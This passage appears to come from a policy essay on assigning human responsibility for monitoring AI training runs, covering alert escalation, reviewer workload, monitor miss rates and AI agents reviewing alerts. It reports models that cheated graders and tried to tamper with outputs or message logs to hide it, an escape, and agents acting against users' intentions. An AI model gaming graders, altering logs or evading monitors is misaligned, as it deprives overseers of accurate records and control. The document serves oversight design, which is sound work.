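Alerts need a stricter order of responsibility. One named responder should be on call at any time, and the page should go to a named deputy if that person does not answer within ten minutes. If nobody has resolved a serious alert after 30 minutes, the run should stop automatically. Each person is then responsible for the alert for a fixed period.

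If a run is easy to stop, responders may stop it unnecessarily. Five such stops a month, at eight hours each, would take up about 6 per cent of the company's training time. That loss may be worth accepting to avoid another escape, but a lead with a deadline will want fewer alarms. Any change to the alarm settings should therefore need the safety executive's approval, and the time lost to false alarms should be stated openly.

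### Too few people to watch every run

Four people familiar with OpenAI's procedures told Reuters that the company often runs several evaluations at once and that employees sometimes struggle to keep up with the data. As The Decoder recounts their remarks, the models under evaluation ran on a separate system that nobody monitored by default. OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring, but automated monitors also create work for people.

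Suppose the six-week run produces two million attempts, of which 200 are dangerous. A monitor catches 95 per cent of the dangerous attempts and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the others. That gives 190 correct warnings and about 10,000 false ones. Checking them all at five minutes each would take about 850 hours, which would occupy three to four people full time throughout the run. Only one warning in 54 would be real, so reviewers would soon get used to dismissing them.

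A second monitor could examine the flagged attempts. If it kept 90 per cent of the real warnings and 5 per cent of the false ones, the reviewers would need 56 hours to read about 670 cases, of which about a quarter would be real. But the two monitors together would miss 29 of the 200 dangerous attempts, compared with 10 for the first monitor alone. These numbers assume that the monitors make different mistakes, which is doubtful if both are versions of the same model.

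Reading randomly chosen attempts is a useful check on the monitors, but only for common faults. Someone who reads 300 attempts has a 95 per cent chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs in one attempt in 100. For the dangerous behaviour in this example, which occurs in one attempt in 10,000, the chance is only about 3 per cent.

Assigning duties does not make up for a shortage of reviewers. Before the run, the research executive should have to show that enough people are available to handle the expected warnings, and the lead should slow the run if unread warnings pile up. Otherwise the on-call responder has a duty nobody could fulfil. A METR report in May 2026, covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, so serious cases are common enough to plan for.

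### When AI agents do the work

AI agents could do much of the work in the table, including writing graders, reading attempts and sorting alerts, and may do some of it better than tired people. Ryan and colleagues allow an AI system to hold a task, marked with an asterisk. But an AI system is not a legal person, and they do not consider it a moral agent, so it cannot be liable or blameworthy if the task goes wrong. They mention a proposal to program AI systems to be responsible, but note that nobody knows a practical way to do it.

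Every task with an asterisk therefore needs a person who is accountable for it. Choosing whoever was nearest would be unfair. Ryan and colleagues use the term "liability sink" for a human operator who takes the blame for AI output they didn't create and may not even have understood. The accountable person needs to be able to see what the agent did, with enough time to check it and the power to reject it.

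Checking requires records that the agents cannot alter. OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to erase or tamper with their outputs or message logs to stop automated graders from detecting that they had cheated. None of the observed attempts changed the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately receive, and OpenAI found little evidence of attempts to deceive human reviewers. A company that uses agents as reviewers should still keep the logs where those agents cannot alter them, and name a person responsible for protecting the logs.

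Suppose an agent sorts the alerts overnight and dismisses one that turns out to be an escape. The on-call responder never saw the alert and so shouldn't be blamed. Whoever allowed the agent to dismiss alerts without human review should be held responsible. In this allocation, that would be the independent safety executive, who approves changes to the alarm settings. The executive could let the agent close minor alerts, have a person read a sample of them each morning, and require every serious alert to wake someone.
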